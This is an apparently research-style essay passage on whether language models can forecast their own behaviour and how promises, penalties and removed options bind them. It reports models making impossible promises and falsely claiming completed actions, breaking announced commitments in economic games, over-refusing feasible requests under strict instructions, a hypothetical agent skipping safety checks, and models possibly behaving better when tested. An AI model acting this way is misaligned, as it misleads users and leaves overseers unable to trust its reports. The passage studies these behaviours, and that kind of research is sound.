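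Much of the conflict disappears if predicting a single reply and predicting a general tendency are different abilities. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the 2024 training with 30,000 examples. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting its reply to a single prompt rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its forecasts of its general tendencies and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that the model's activations already contain information about a reply when it reads the prompt, but don't represent how often it would reply that way across many situations. They have not tested this explanation directly.

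An agent has to choose a commitment device before it meets the exact situation, so it usually needs to know how it tends to choose. The evidence that language models have privileged access to their own behavior is weakest for this kind of knowledge.

### Promises that models do not keep

A promise is also a forecast of one's own behaviour. In *Empty Commitments* (October 2026), Tang, Shen and colleagues studied promises that a model cannot keep, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it. They gave models 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, call-backs, later deliveries and memory across conversations.

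Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, given no tools and no information about when they would run, failed in 45.9% of their replies. They made an impossible promise in 37.2% and falsely claimed to have done something in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, because it usually explained that it could not do what the user wanted. It also judged every model's replies, including its own. Human reviewers found that the judging system sometimes mistook an honest refusal for a promise. Tang and colleagues calculate that even if every such disagreement was a false alarm, the smaller models still failed in at least 31.5% of replies.

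These failures occur because the model is wrong about its options, not because its preferences change, so no penalty for breaking a promise could make the model keep it. Information should help, and the researchers compared three remedies. The first told the model when it runs and what it can remember. The second added strict instructions to use the right tool or decline. The third checked each finished reply and had the model rewrite the faulty ones.

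| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduling tool | Refusals of feasible requests, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 7% |
| Stating the facts | −20.9 points | no real change | +1.9 points |
| Strict instructions | −40.6 points | −4.4 points | +8.8 points |
| Checking and rewriting | −42.5 points | −12.5 points | +0.8 points |

Even with the scheduling tool, the smaller models sometimes promised a reminder and didn't set one. This happened with 7.6% of the promises that needed the tool, excluding replies that mainly asked for more details. None of the remedies reliably made the models use the tool, and rewriting only removed the promise.

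A model may also make a feasible plan and forget it. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested whether eight models remembered to do 81 tasks at the right moment during a simulated week of 80 steps. The F1 score falls when a model misses a task or acts at the wrong time. Models averaged 60.0% without help and 65.1% when they could choose to receive regular reminders to check their messages and the time. With compulsory reminders, they averaged 57.8% (every 30 minutes) and 56.6% (every 60 minutes), because they acted at the wrong time much more often. No method got models to complete more than half of the tasks that carried over from one day to another.

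The apparent benefit of letting models choose their own aids depends heavily on one small model, Qwen3-8B, which improved from 42.0% to 71.9% with optional reminders. Without it, the average gain over no reminders shrinks from 5.1 points to 1.5, though optional reminders still beat compulsory ones by several points. Reminders help an agent that forgets its plan, but not one that remembers the plan and no longer wants to follow it.

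*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep promises that they remember and are able to keep, using six standard games from economics. The prompt gave the model its own public announcement and the other players' announcements, then asked for its actual move. Nine models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. In most of these cases, their stated reasoning did not acknowledge breaking a promise.

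In one of the games, each of three players can put up to 5 tokens into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. A player gets back only half a token for each one contributed, so someone who announces 5 tokens and gives none ends up 2.5 tokens better off than by keeping their word.

The experiment was a hard test of promise-keeping because the researchers wrote the announcements, so the models had not chosen to promise anything, the prompts told them to maximise their payout, and breaking a promise brought no penalty. We also can't tell from the 56.6% figure whether the announcements restrained the models at all without knowing what they would have done with no announcement. The models did seem to give some weight to others' interests, since they took profitable deviations in 38% of cases when doing so would harm the group, compared with 73% when it would not.

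### What a flattering forecast would do to a penalty

None of these experiments let a language model choose a penalty for itself, so applying the theory of commitment to these models requires inference. A model that underestimates how often it will misbehave resembles an agent whose β̂ is above its true β, so it would tend to choose penalties that are too weak.

Suppose a coding agent is sometimes tempted to skip a safety check. The temptation's strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the agent gives in when the strength is above 7, which happens 30% of the time. The agent thinks it can resist any temptation up to 8.5, so it forecasts that it will give in 15% of the time. That error is about as large as the flattering bias. A penalty of 1 for skipping the check raises the strongest temptation the agent can resist by 1.

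| | What the agent expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Skips without a penalty | 15% | 30% |
| Skips with a penalty of 1 | 5% | 20% |
| Average penalty paid per occasion | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Harm per skipped check that would justify the penalty | above 0.5 | above 2 |

An agent that wants to cut its failures to 5% chooses a penalty of 1, but it needs 2.5. The weak penalty still prevents some failures, much as it did for the worker who could make a partial effort. But if each skipped check does a net harm of, say, 1, adopting the penalty leaves the agent worse off.

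However, many of the models' forecasts were exactly zero, and an agent that acted on those forecasts would resemble a fully naive agent. It would choose no penalty, so it would avoid useless fines but also get no help from commitment.

In one respect the models' errors are worse than a wrong β̂. Adding 15 points to every forecast would correct the average in this example, but the model would still put its penalties in the wrong places, because with a correlation of +0.04 its forecasts are almost useless for identifying risky situations.

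The comparison also assumes that a model would act on the forecast it reports. If "I would not" is only a phrase the model was trained to produce, the model might choose its penalties on some other basis, and the survey answers would be weak evidence of which ones it would choose.

### Promises, penalties and removed options

The three ways of binding a learned system make different demands on it:

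| | Stated promise | Penalty | Removed option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to predict the system's behaviour | the system | whoever sets the penalty | whoever decides what to remove |
| What the system must respond to | its earlier words | the threatened loss | nothing |
| If keeping to the plan becomes harmful | it can break the promise | it can pay | it has no way out |
| Likely failure | it can't or won't do what it promised | the penalty is too weak, or has no effect | it loses useful actions |

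A promise with nothing to enforce it gives the weakest protection, because it depends on both the system's forecast of its own behaviour and its willingness to keep the promise. It may still help others plan if the system has kept similar promises before.

A penalty works only if it changes what the system does, and it may not change what a language model does. During training, developers can subtract a penalty from the reward, and the learning algorithm will adjust the weights. A finished model with fixed weights receives no reward, so a penalty can reach it only as text or as the loss of something its task requires, such as its remaining steps. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) doubt that language models respond reliably to the threats and social norms behind many human commitments. Instructions can even backfire, as when some models became less patient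 after being told to think of the future. Calculating the right penalty for a system requires knowing how its behaviour changes as the penalty rises.

Chan and colleagues expect more from software such as smart contracts, programs that make a payment automatically when certain conditions are met. They focus mainly on commitments between agents, rather than on ways for an agent to restrain its own future choices. But an automatic payment also removes the option of not paying, so the contract works whether or not the model would otherwise keep its promise. It also enforces mistaken commitments. For example, an agent that misunderstands its user could irrevocably commit the user's money to a project the user doesn't support.

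Removing an option works even if the system predicts itself badly and doesn't respond to incentives. A model without access to a payment tool can't make payments with it, however wrong its forecasts are. The drawback is lost flexibility, as with the hard commitment in the worked task. The strict instructions in the reminder study removed no options but had a similar effect, leading models to refuse more requests that they could have carried out.

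The models in that study also kept promising to set reminders, though they had no tool for doing so. Removing an option limits what a system does but does not correct its forecasts, so the people who rely on it may need a separate explanation of what it can't do.

Somebody still has to decide which options to remove. Suppose each proper use of a tool is worth 1 and each misuse does harm of 4. Removing the tool is worthwhile if more than 20% of its uses are misuses. A system that forecasts a 15% misuse rate would keep the tool, while a developer who has measured a 30% rate would remove it.

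### Using a measured record

When someone else sets the limits, they can use measured behaviour instead of the system's forecasts, and the first table supports doing so. A different model made better forecasts from a model's record than the model itself did (+0.28 compared with +0.19), and the other models' rates in the same situations predicted best. Laibson's job applicants similarly rely on other people's records.

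Which record to use depends on the behaviour being predicted. Other models' rates predicted performance on the knowledge test well (+0.83) but did not predict violations of airline policy (−0.09), so a developer who cares about those violations needs to measure the model itself.

Those measurements must also come from situations close to the real ones. Blandfort and Pawar had a model write new test scenarios from a description of each condition, then measured behaviour in them. Behaviour in the new scenarios had a correlation of only +0.14 with behaviour in the original tests.

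Setting a penalty requires more information than a failure rate. The figure of 2.5 in the safety-check example depended on the assumption that temptations vary evenly between 0 and 10. A developer would have to try several penalties and observe the response, as the gym researchers did when they varied the payment per visit. The failure rate and the values at stake are enough to decide whether to remove an option.

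A record of a model's behaviour can also mislead. Further training may change that behaviour, as it did in the self-prediction experiments. And a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in use. Blandfort and Pawar could not rule this out for the frontier models that never misbehaved in some of their evaluations. Limits based on such a record would be too loose because the record, much like the model's own overly favourable forecast, would overstate how well the model behaves in use.
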